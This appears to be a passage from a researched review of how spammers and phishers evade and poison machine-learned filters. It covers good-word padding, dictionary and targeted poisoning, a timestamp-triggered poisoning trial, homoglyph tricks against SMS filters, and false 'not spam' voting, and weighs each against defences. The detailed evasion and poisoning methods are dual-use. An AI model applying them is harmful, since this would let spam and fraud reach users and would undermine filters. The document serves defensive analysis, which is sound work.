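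Mail providers don't share their filters, and they deliberately keep some things secret. Facebook showed suspected phishers their own messages as if they had been delivered, but hid them from the intended victims. This delays the attacker's next move, which is useful even if he eventually finds out. The principle only rules out relying on secrecy alone.

Poisoning may take even less knowledge. Alina Oprea, a co-author of NIST's catalogue, said that most of the attacks in it are "fairly easy to mount" and that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough for poisoning. In practice, the difficulty depends on whether an outsider can get those samples into the training data and whether the provider limits how much any one user's reports count.

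Biggio and Roli acknowledge that designers who test a filter in advance can only simulate attacks they have thought of. Even a text filter built to withstand every possible choice of words would not have helped in 2005, when spammers moved their text into images.

### When reacting is enough

Biggio and Roli also concede that in some applications, reacting to attacks can be more convenient and effective than relying only on prevention. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, worked out conditions under which this is true.

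In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes an attacker could take. Money spent on a route makes it more expensive to use. They measure the attacker's success by his return:

return on attack = payoff / cost

Suppose a spammer earns $8 from an attack through hijacked accounts and $2 from one that uses disguised wording. The defender has ten units of budget, and each unit adds $1 to the cost of the attack it defends against. The best fixed defence puts eight units on accounts and two on wording, so the spammer only breaks even on either attack. If the defender worried equally about both and split the budget evenly, the spammer would earn $8 for every $5 he spent on attacks through hijacked accounts.

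To find the best split in advance, the defender has to know what each route is worth to the spammer. The reactive defender starts with no such knowledge and spends nothing on a route until someone uses it. In a simple version of Barth and colleagues' method, each attack doubles the weight of the route that the spammer used, and the defender divides the budget in proportion to the weights. A spammer who always chose the most profitable route would then act as follows:

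| Attack | Route | Spammer's cost | Budget afterwards (accounts / wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts | $0 | 10 / 0 |
| 2 | Wording | $0 | 5 / 5 |
| 3 | Accounts | $5 | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| 4 | Accounts | $6.67 | 8 / 2 |

After four attacks, the defender reaches the best split. The published method also varies the size of the steps over time. Barth and colleagues proved that, if the contest lasts long enough, the attacker's overall return against such a defender is at most slightly higher than against the best fixed defence. This is true even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender has spent the budget. A defender can therefore wait for attacks before spending money to stop them, without relying on secrecy.

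But the first two attacks in the example cost the spammer nothing. Barth and colleagues therefore assume that no single attack is catastrophic. They also assume that the defender can see past attacks and move money freely between defences. Ordinary spam fits these assumptions fairly well, because each missed message does little harm, users report many of them, and the provider retrains its filter anyway.

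The proof's conditions fit fraud less well, because one forged invoice can ruin a small company, and they fail for poisoning that no one notices. The proof also assumes a defender can add protection in small amounts, but a robust model is a large investment that takes time to build. The case for preparing in advance is therefore strongest where losses are large, hidden or irreversible.

### Money spent on unlikely attacks

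A worst-case test shows how much damage an attack could do but not how likely anyone is to try it. A company that ranks threats by their worst possible outcome may therefore spend money defending against attacks that never happen.

Even people who promote this kind of testing see the problem. MITRE, a non-profit US research organization, compiled a catalogue of attacks on machine learning with Microsoft. In a MITRE interview about the catalogue, MITRE's Mikel Rodriguez said that testers should work with real threats and that those who try to imagine every possible one will "never get anywhere". *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions.

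Raff and colleagues reviewed eight published cases that had been presented as real-world attacks. They judged that four would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. One was a hat with a printed pattern that confuses face recognition but makes the wearer conspicuous to other people. Another was an attack that copied Proofpoint's spam filter but did not target other parts of the detection system. However, a spammer who could already get past those other parts might be satisfied with beating the filter.

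### What became of Gartner's forecast

Advocates of stronger defences have cited Gartner's forecast for 2022 to show that the threat was real. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, without giving figures. It then quoted Gartner's forecast that 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the 30% as a share of all cyberattacks, which would be a far bolder claim, and date the forecast to 2020. Gartner published it in October 2019, in a report on technology trends for 2020.

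Even the correct wording is hard to test, because it's unclear what counts as an "AI cyberattack". Gartner (2019) included both the protection of AI systems and attackers' use of AI under "AI security" in its list of trends. A count that included every phishing email written with AI would give a very different percentage from one limited to attacks on AI systems.

The closest available evidence on whether the forecast came true is a Gartner survey from October to December 2021, a year before the forecast period ended. According to BigDATAwire's *Half of AI Models Never Make It to Production* (2022), it had 699 respondents in the US, Germany and the UK. Gartner (2022) reported that 41% of organizations had experienced a known AI privacy breach or security incident. Of those organizations, 60% said that an insider had compromised data, and Gartner concluded that companies' worries about AI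 security were "often misplaced". VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* adds that 27% of the incidents were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. That category could include ordinary break-ins, so the figure can't be compared with the forecast's 30%.

Gartner (2025) later surveyed 302 security leaders and found that 32% of their organizations had experienced an attack through an AI application's prompt in the previous 12 months. This survey can't test the forecast either, because it measured a share of organizations, whereas the forecast concerned a share of attacks. Since these figures don't show whether the forecast came true, the forecast supports neither side.

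### The next easiest way in

Raff and colleagues warn that the model will become the easiest way in once other defences improve. That doesn't yet seem to have happened at hospitals. They think this is because criminals can still make money from hospitals with ransomware, which takes less effort.

Facebook's experience suggests how the change might happen. In 2011, spammers tricked users into pasting malicious code into their own browsers. Once Facebook had blocked this well enough, the spammers switched to malicious browser extensions, which the company's engineer said involved much more friction for them. Better defences pushed the attackers towards a harder method, but it still exploited users' trust and didn't require them to study Facebook's models.

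An attacker who loses his cheapest method will usually try the next cheapest. If three methods cost $10, $30 and $200 per successful campaign, blocking the first makes the $30 method attractive and leaves the $200 one unused. Raff and colleagues' concession is therefore a good reason to track the costs of different attacks and plan ahead, but they don't say when computed attacks will become the cheapest.

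### Where the two camps disagree

Those who emphasize cheaper attacks and those who want worst-case defences both accept that spammers adapt and that experts can fool learned models. Their remaining disagreements depend largely on questions of fact:

- Do attacks developed on a substitute model get past a complete filter in service, and how long do they keep working once the provider retrains it?
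- What does such an attack cost in total, including skilled labour, compared with rewording messages by hand or buying hijacked accounts?
- Are criminals already using computed attacks without anyone noticing? Apruzzese and colleagues admit that it's extremely hard to tell from a finished sample whether its maker used gradients or guessed.
- How much harm does a new attack do before the defender responds, and how much of it can the defender undo?
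- How quickly are the cheaper methods becoming more expensive, and are computed attacks becoming cheaper?

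## Do laboratory attacks work on filters in use?

Most published attacks beat the filter that the researchers chose to attack. Whether they would also beat a filter in use depends on the access the researchers assumed an attacker would have, such as a copy of the model, a score for every attempt, unlimited attempts or influence over the training data. In early experiments on email filters, researchers assumed generous access to simple models. Later, researchers tested attacks on products that people use, and a few checked whether the altered message still reached its readers and fooled them.

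### Words that pass one person's filter

Spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages by August 2003, when Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that the trick wasn't working and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam. Other experts were divided, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that added words could defeat Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that they had little effect.

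Graham-Cumming's experiments in 2004 had mixed results. When he added random words to a spam and received no feedback, only 0.04% of the altered messages got past POPFile. With feedback, he found words that worked, but it took 10,000 messages.

Those words worked on one person's filter. A contributor to a mailing list pointed out that a spammer could skip the 10,000 messages and collect words from web pages that mention the victim's address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this. About 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address were "pure ham". This method was less effective than the one with feedback, but he considered it practical.

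This method requires no access to the filter, but the victim must have left enough text on the web, and the spammer has to repeat the search for every recipient. A contributor to the same thread, *spam classification breaker*, described an easier method that spammers used only very rarely. The spammer replies to someone's post on a public mailing list and quotes the whole post, which is full of words that the victim's filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. Even that takes far more work than sending one message to millions of people, so both methods suit a fraudster with a few valuable targets better than a spammer.

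Results from one filter may not apply to another, even when both are Bayesian. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 test by Wittel and Wu, who got spam past SpamBayes, a popular free filter, by adding 100 random words or 50 common ones. Neither method worked on another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most such filters use heavily. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes a weakness in how POPFile counted words. POPFile counted every repetition of a word within a message, which a spammer could exploit, while SpamBayes counted only the number of messages that contained the word.

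### Good words against a shared filter

When millions of users share one filter, a spammer can reuse the same words on all of them. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied this case in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which chooses its weights to separate spam from ham as well as possible. They measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

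An attacker without feedback has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers had already used them. Common English words helped, but the attack needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Choosing words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked best. This took 112 words against naive Bayes, with news articles as the source of ordinary English, and 149 against maximum entropy, with Usenet discussions as the source.

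These two figures depend on choosing the right source of words, and an attacker without feedback wouldn't know which one to use. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the attack needed 735 words. The worst source against naive Bayes was Usenet, which took 257 words.

With feedback, the attacker starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and a spam message that doesn't. He changes the legitimate message into the spam, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the cutoff. He then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer procedure also finds which good words are strongest.

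| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail, but an attacker with feedback needed only about a third as many words to fool it. Some of its accuracy came from a few very large weights, which such an attacker looks for. When Lowd and Meek reduced those weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words.

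Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A small organization with its own filter therefore has some protection, because spammers gain little by getting past it.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, adding the first good words found to spam cut the amount blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy. After the filters were retrained on mail that included padded spam, the same attack made almost no difference, but it still used the words that the filters had just learned to associate with spam. A real attacker could search for new words using several thousand more queries, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers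 can find them.

They also attacked the models without the other checks a mail service would add. Their results show how weak a linear text filter is when a patient attacker can test messages against it, and how quickly his word list becomes less effective. The results don't measure how much padded spam would have reached Hotmail's users.

### Poisoning with correctly labelled spam

Retraining gives attackers another opportunity, because the filter learns from their messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, developed the attack described earlier, in which spam full of ordinary words teaches a filter to block legitimate mail. They imagined an organization that retrains SpamBayes every week on everyone's mail. The organization correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam, so the attack needs no accounts or false labels,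 unlike the "not spam" reports on Gmail.

Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages. A word that appears in 20% of the ham and 1% of the spam has a spam-to-ham ratio of 1 to 20. If an attacker sends 20 more spam messages that contain the word, it then appears in 30 of 1,020 spam messages, or 2.9%, and its ratio rises to about 1 to 6.8.

The word still counts in a message's favour, only less than before. Rarer words change sides. Take a colleague's surname that appears in five ham messages and one spam:

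| | Common innocent word | Colleague's surname |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ham | 20% | 0.5% |
| Share of spam before | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ratio before | 1 to 20 | 1 to 5 |
| Share of spam after 20 poisoned messages | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Ratio after | 1 to 6.8 | 4.1 to 1 |

The attack changes the spam scores of all the words in the poisoned messages at once. Suppose a legitimate email contains four words like the surname and nothing else of note. Before the attack, a naive Bayes filter that expects equal amounts of spam and legitimate email would put the odds at 625 to 1 that the email is legitimate. After the attack, it would put them at about 290 to 1 that the email is spam.

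SpamBayes turns the same comparison into a score between 0 and 1:

score of a word = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of ham with the word)

By this formula, the surname's score rises from 0.17 to 0.80. SpamBayes also moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, because it has little evidence about them. Twenty poisoned messages add evidence about the surname, so SpamBayes moves its new score less.

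Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They added 101 messages, about 1% of the total, each containing the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet posts. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 such messages contain 6.4 times as many words as the entire original collection. At that rate, the 101 messages made up about three quarters of the text the filter learned from. Each was roughly 300 times as long as an average email, so a simple length limit would exclude them. Nelson and colleagues say an attacker could adjust the messages to avoid such checks, but splitting the same text into normal-length emails would take about 32,000 emails, three times the number in the filter's original training mail.

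The attack is also harder against a large provider. If its filter learns from a billion messages, 1% of those messages is 10 million, and the provider can choose which messages the filter learns from.

### Blocking one chosen message

An attacker who wants to block a single email needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. He sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees, so that the filter will block the bid after training on the spam.

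The test used an inbox of 5,000 messages, with 20 legitimate emails as targets. The attacker sent 300 messages, which is 6% of the inbox, although the paper reports 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half of the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

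A real criminal would have more reason to use this attack than the dictionary attack, because a competitor can gain a lot when the victim loses a bid. It also uses ordinary words in messages of ordinary length. But it works only if the victim's filter learns from a small pool of mail. Three hundred messages would have little effect on a global filter that learns from millions, but a small company that trains a filter on its own mail would be vulnerable.

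Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One tests each new message before the filter learns from it, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing how many other emails they get wrong. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails sorted correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cutoff caught every dictionary message and no ordinary spam. The test couldn't detect messages aimed at a single email, because they affect an email that hasn't arrived yet.

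The other defence adjusts the filter's cutoffs to the current scores. Poisoning raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam together, so the filter should still be able to tell them apart. With this defence, no legitimate mail ended up in the spam folder. But almost all spam landed in SpamBayes's "unsure" category, even when only 1% of the training mail was poisoned, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

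Poisoning a filter to let spam through seems to be much harder. In 2006 Graham-Cumming flooded a Bayesian filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. A word's weight depended on the share of spam that contained it, so the flood made every real spam word look rarer in spam. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered, or about 3,400 for each one. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning is real but "either impractical or defeatable". That seems right for spammers trying to sell something, but less so for someone trying to block a rival's mail.

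### Four ways to win a contest

In the 2021 phishing-evasion contest, contestants attacked seven detectors they hadn't built. They received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that the detectors accepted the pages, without changing how the pages looked. They couldn't see inside the detectors, but they received a probability of phishing for each page they submitted, and a value below 0.1 counted as success. They could submit as often as they liked for six weeks.

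Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organizers broke ties by query count, so the team with 320 won. It was the last of the four to finish, on day 42.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission records and explain why. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. They gave up the plan when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. Instead, they waited to see how others did and used their knowledge of web pages to get more from each query. The person who came third worked alone, first submitted on day 5 and had a perfect score by day 12. The team with 9,982 queries automated its submissions and probably spent little human effort on them.

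If every day up to the last submission counts as work, the winners spent 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant spent 12. This exaggerates the difference, because the winners spent part of that time waiting, but they still used weeks of expert time to save 288 queries. A criminal would do this only if queries were scarce, for example because each one risked the loss of an account.

The contest also shows that one skilled person could defeat seven detectors in under two weeks. But he could see a precise score after every change, so he knew whether he was getting closer, and nobody blocked him for trying hundreds of times. A phisher who tests pages on a mail provider or browser usually learns only whether the pages got through.

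### Attacks on a browser's filter

Phishers can get around the lack of scores if the filter runs on their own computer. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked the phishing page filter that Google had built into Chrome. The filter used 2,130 rules with learned weights. They worked out rules by comparing them with data from thousands of websites, then changed each phishing page until its score fell below the cutoff. All of their attacks succeeded, taking less than a second per page on average, and the pages looked and worked as before.

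Google retrained this filter every day, but that wouldn't have stopped the attack. Retraining changed the weights but left in place many of the same clues that were easy for attackers to alter. One version of the attack used only the rules and ignored the weights, and it also succeeded every time.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, found a similar pattern in four types of model. They scored each change to a website by how long it would take. A change that a phisher can make within a day scored one or two units, and one that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, scored at least four. The models' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median effort needed to evade each was the same, two units. More than 80% of the lowest-effort evasions relied on three easily changed features. Allagan and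 colleagues chose the scores themselves and changed entries in a table rather than real pages, so the exact figure means little. But the result supports Facebook's practice of choosing features that are hard to fake, since the more accurate models were no harder to evade while the easily changed features remained.

Lei and colleagues also tried their finished pages on Bitdefender TrafficLight, a browser add-on whose workings they didn't know. Up to 81.25% of the pages got past it. This is some of the best evidence that an attacker can develop an attack against one filter and use it against another without sending thousands of test queries.

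However, the researchers measured their highest success rate on a filter that was unusually easy to study. They looked at several other detectors, but most were unavailable or didn't give a score for each page, and even their black-box attack needed that score.

Lei and colleagues also built a defence that compares the structure of each new page with phishing pages found recently. It caught all 915 altered pages they tried. This fits what Berlin, of Sophos, predicted: attacks made by one tool would have something in common that defenders could block. But they hadn't designed the attack to avoid this defence, and an attacker who knew about it might have made more varied pages.

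### Altered text messages on real phones

An alteration helps an attacker only if it survives delivery. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (September 2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues checked this before testing spam filters for text messages. They sent ten messages with each type of alteration to an Android phone and an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and over RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and homoglyphs (letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones) arrived intact. The sending app corrupted hidden codes that reverse the order of the text. Earlier studies had counted such codes among the most effective attacks on language software.

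Salman and colleagues then sent spam to phones with three filtering apps and recorded by hand which messages each app flagged. The table shows the share of spam detected.

| App | Unaltered | Space inside a word | Similar word | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

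Putting a space inside a word, which anyone can do by hand, worked almost as well as the invisible changes. None of these changes requires gradients. They exploit how a filter splits text into words or characters, and spammers can test them on their own phones.

The results apply only to the part of the defence that reads the text. Salman and colleagues used a new SIM card so that the sender's reputation and the phone networks' own filters wouldn't affect the outcome. A spammer who sent thousands of messages from a new SIM card would have to get past those filters too. An app's 41% detection rate for altered messages might therefore be a serious problem only if the network hadn't already stopped most of the campaign.

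Some filters performed poorly even without an attack. Salman and colleagues also tested three general spam-detection services on unaltered text messages. SpamHunter missed 85% of the spam and OOPSpam missed 69%, while Plino wrongly flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. The vendors hadn't built these services for text messages, so the results are weak evidence of how they perform on email.

Altering a message can also make it easier to detect. One of the free models that Salman and colleagues downloaded detected 78.3% of unaltered spam but 89.0% of spam with an extra letter in its keywords. Six others detected less of the altered spam than of the unaltered spam. A spammer who can't test his messages doesn't know whether a change will help them get past the filter.

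### How far training on attacks helps

Salman and colleagues also trained their own filter, based on the language model BERT. It detected 99.0% of unaltered spam and at least 94% under most of the attacks, but only 41.3% when the spam contained homoglyphs. After they added examples of every attack to its training data, it detected 99.5% of the homoglyph messages.

They then trained another version on just two kinds of alteration, inserted letters and invisible characters. It did almost as well on other misspellings that were not in its training data, but detected only 79.7% of messages with homoglyphs. Training on known attacks helped more against similar attacks than against a different kind. A defender who trains a filter on last year's attacks would have the same problem with new kinds.

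The version trained on all the attacks was slightly less accurate on ordinary messages, at 98.93% instead of 99.33%. By Raff and colleagues' equation, if all errors are equally harmful, this loss of 0.4 percentage points is worth accepting once about 0.4% of messages are attacks that would otherwise succeed. But this version also wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages, up from 0.30%. If only 5% of incoming messages were spam, about one in seven flagged messages would be legitimate.

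Combining several filters and flagging a message if any one of them classified it as spam also caught more altered spam. With three of the team's own models, this rule raised detection of homoglyph messages to 83.4%, compared with 45.4% when a majority had to agree. But it also flags every legitimate message that any of the three filters mistakes for spam, so Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for bank messages and for advertising.

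### Do people still fall for altered pages?

An attack that gets past the filter may still make the reader suspicious. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people screenshots of web pages and asked whether each page was legitimate. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones. The others saw phishing pages that had got past a detector, some altered by the researchers and some made by real phishers.

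| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognized |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered with typos | 85% |
| Altered with extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Made by real phishers | 63% |

Typos made people suspicious, but the other changes had no measurable effect, even when they were large. Only three of the 89 comments about pages with a new background mentioned the background.

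Even adding typos might help a phisher, because he could gain more victims by getting past the filter than he loses by making the page look worse. The researchers' own detector caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages. If it blocked those pages, only two of every 100 people sent to one would see it, and about one would be fooled. If all 100 saw a page with typos that had got past the detector, about 15 would be fooled. If the page had a new background instead, about 50 would be fooled. These estimates assume that the altered pages always get past the detector.

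The participants in Yuan and colleagues' study knew that it was about phishing, so people who are busy with something else would probably recognize fewer of the phishing pages. The participants judged pictures of web pages, and Salman and colleagues didn't test whether people trust altered text messages. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that readers might notice misspelled words. However, readers can't see invisible characters, and good homoglyphs look like normal letters.

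### What the research left out

Experiments like these are a small part of the field. The 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed were mostly about neural networks and images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems. The papers rarely covered the linear models, hand-written rules and combinations of checks that make up much of a spam defence.

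The count covers only four leading security conferences, and researchers often present work on spam elsewhere. Lowd and Meek presented theirs at a conference on email, and Yuan and colleagues did so at one on the web. The figures are therefore better evidence of what the security field rewarded than of how much anyone knew about spam filters.

Two newer reviews cover related subjects. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews attacks on AI systems that search the web and write reports. Of the works it covers, 55.9% used simulated or offline data and 32.4% used the real web. Hardly any of the tests of defences included an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews defences that use neural networks to generate realistic fake data. It found evidence relevant to practical use, including tests in laboratory set-ups,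 in 61 of 231 studies. It found no defence that had been shown to work over a long period in service. Each review defines realistic testing differently, so these percentages can't be compared with the 20% from the four conferences. They do suggest that offline testing has remained common as research has moved beyond its early focus on images.

### Which results carry over

Attacks that need the least access are the most likely to work outside the laboratory. Anyone can insert a space or a homoglyph and test the result on their own phone, or take apart a filter that runs in their own browser. Lei and colleagues' success with TrafficLight and the copied Proofpoint model both suggest that some of these attacks also work on closed products. Retraining should also help in practice, though mainly against tricks already used against the filter.

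The strongest laboratory results depend on access that spammers usually lack. The winners of the phishing contest saw exact scores. Lowd and Meek's nine-word attack took almost 69,000 queries, and Nelson and colleagues' poisoning attack required the filter to train on messages hundreds of times longer than normal. A large provider can make all of these attacks harder by hiding scores, limiting accounts and choosing its training data carefully. A small organization that trains a filter on its own mail has fewer of these protections, but it is also a less profitable target.

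Other obstacles have shrunk since the experiments. In 2005, Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker could use a language model to hide a list of good words in plausible sentences, and this is now easy to do.

None of these experiments sent altered spam in bulk through a large mail provider's complete defences and counted how much reached the inbox. Google or Microsoft could run such a test on its own service. Outside researchers would have to send large amounts of spam, and the provider would probably close their accounts.

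## What spammers and phishers have been seen to do

Spammers, unlike outside researchers, test large mail providers' complete defences every day. Most public evidence of their methods comes from companies that run or sell filters, and it shows what attackers tried much more clearly than how often they succeeded.

### False reports on Gmail

Google regularly sees bulk "not spam" reports on Gmail from some of the most advanced spammer groups, according to Bursztein. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

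Google receives every report, so it was in a good position to notice false ones. But Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts took part or how Google told false reports from honest mistakes. Google also published no measure of the attempts' effect, such as how much extra spam reached inboxes. The spammers' persistence suggests that they expected to gain something, but it doesn't prove that they gained anything, because a false report takes so little effort that even a small chance of success could make it worthwhile.

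Bursztein recommends three countermeasures, presumably based on Google's own practice. One is to limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Suppose 1,000 accounts each report 1,000 spam messages as legitimate. With no limit, the filter would learn from a million false labels. If it accepted only five reports per account, it would learn from 5,000. The provider can also give less weight to each further report from the same account. If the second report counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 1,000 reports would together count as much as about 7.5 full reports.

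Engineers can also compare each newly trained filter with the previous one by running both on the same mail, acting only on the old filter's verdicts, and checking where the two disagree. If the new filter would deliver thousands of pill advertisements that the old one blocked, the engineers can find out why before releasing it.

The remaining safeguard is a fixed test set, a curated collection of known attacks and normal mail that every new filter must classify correctly. It helps against an attacker who shifts the boundary between spam and normal mail so slowly that each new filter differs little from the last. Testing every release on the same messages should reveal the accumulated change, provided they include the kind of spam the attacker is promoting.

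### How well the countermeasures might work

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the company's engineers tested similar attacks and defences on one of their own filters, DeepQuarantine. The filter is a neural network that holds back suspicious emails while Kaspersky updates its other rules. It learns from emails' technical headers, using labels from the company's main anti-spam engine.

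The engineers imagined an attacker who wants to block a rival's mail, like the contractor in Nelson and colleagues' example. The attacker sends obvious spam with headers that imitate the rival's, so that DeepQuarantine learns to associate those headers with spam. The attack on Gmail aimed instead to get spam delivered, but it also relied on a filter that learns from data outsiders can influence.

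The poisoned model tended strongly to quarantine the rival's mail once false examples made up more than 5% of the training data. For a model trained on 100 million emails, that would take more than 5 million messages, which the engineers thought their monitoring would probably detect. They then gave the false examples a timestamp that matched the day of the model's release. With that change, 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 messages, was enough to teach the model to quarantine the rival's mail on that day.

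The standard accuracy measures hardly changed in either attack. One reason is that the engineers had put the same proportion of false examples in the test data as in the training data, to simulate drawing both from the same stream of mail. The tests therefore counted the poisoned model as correct when it labelled those examples spam. A separate, human-checked test set could have revealed the problem, but only if it contained some of the rival's legitimate mail. The engineers also wondered how long such a set would stay current.

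The researchers also doubted that limits on each source would work, because an attacker can spread messages over a botnet. Measuring how far scores for legitimate mail shifted between the old and new models worked better, exposing most of the poisoned models. It missed one whose timestamp was a year in the future, because that model behaved normally until then.

### Millions of Hotmail accounts

The most detailed claim that false reports succeeded concerns Microsoft's Hotmail. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several others, alleging that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark the defendants' spam as legitimate. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), Microsoft's general manager for safety services, described the 
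operation as one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail.

Online Media Daily's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* gives more details from the complaint. The accounts allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen's then told Microsoft that the messages couldn't be spam, since the statistics showed that many people wanted them. Microsoft believed him and unblocked the mail.

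The false reports therefore distorted the filter's statistics and also misled Microsoft's staff. Google's three countermeasures might not have prevented that, because a person who overrides a filter can undo its protections. The staff would have had to check who was moving the messages, not just how many people appeared to be.

These are Microsoft's allegations in a lawsuit, but the company had little reason to invent the embarrassing detail that it had unblocked the spam itself. Mizhen didn't respond to Online Media Daily's request for comment. He had settled an earlier Microsoft lawsuit by agreeing to pay $2 million and to stop sending spam to Hotmail users. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) presents the new case as a warning to any developer whose filter learns from user feedback.

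Microsoft also alleged that the defendants joined two of its programmes under false pretences to get detailed data about their own mailings (Claburn, 2010, *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*). Microsoft ran these programmes partly to help legitimate marketers get their mail delivered. A spammer normally has to use test accounts to work out how a provider treats his mail, so such data could have saved the defendants much of that work.

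Claburn also reports that one defendant allegedly sold verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. In the earlier example, a limit of five reports per account would force a spammer to use 200,000 accounts to file a million false reports. Those accounts would cost $3,000 at the 2010 price, so how well a per-account limit works depends on how well the provider can keep accounts scarce.

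### Votes from hijacked accounts

Spammers can also vote through other people's accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of voting data from a large web mail provider and found bots using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' internet addresses keep sending for longer.

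Hijacked accounts are harder to screen out than new ones, because their owners may have used them honestly for years. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore grouped accounts that behaved alike. A spammer who wants to get his own mail past the filter needs many accounts to vote for the same senders, and honest users have no reason to vote together. The method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as earlier grouping methods for finding accounts that send spam.

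This is stronger evidence than Google's of how common false voting was, because it includes a count and a method and comes from researchers who had access to the votes. However, the accounts were only "potentially" compromised, and the count doesn't measure how much additional spam users received.

*Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran's dissertation (2011), reports that spammers also probed the blacklists of known spam-sending addresses that many providers consult. A spammer who knows which of his machines are on a blacklist can send from the others without changing the message. The dissertation also reports that spammers sent spam from hijacked blocks of internet addresses.

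### Text that only the filter reads

The repeated-attachment trick on Gmail, which Bursztein dates to a few years before 2018, relied on the filter counting reputable domains in a part of the message that Gmail didn't display.

Bursztein classes this as keyword stuffing, which means adding words to a message or page so that software rates it more favorably. The spammer needed to know how Gmail displayed attachments, which he could learn by sending mail to himself, and had to guess that well-known domains would help. He didn't need to know the filter's weights. Bursztein calls it an attempt to evade detection and doesn't report how many messages got through. Google could have blocked this method by making the filter ignore any part of a message that Gmail wouldn't display.

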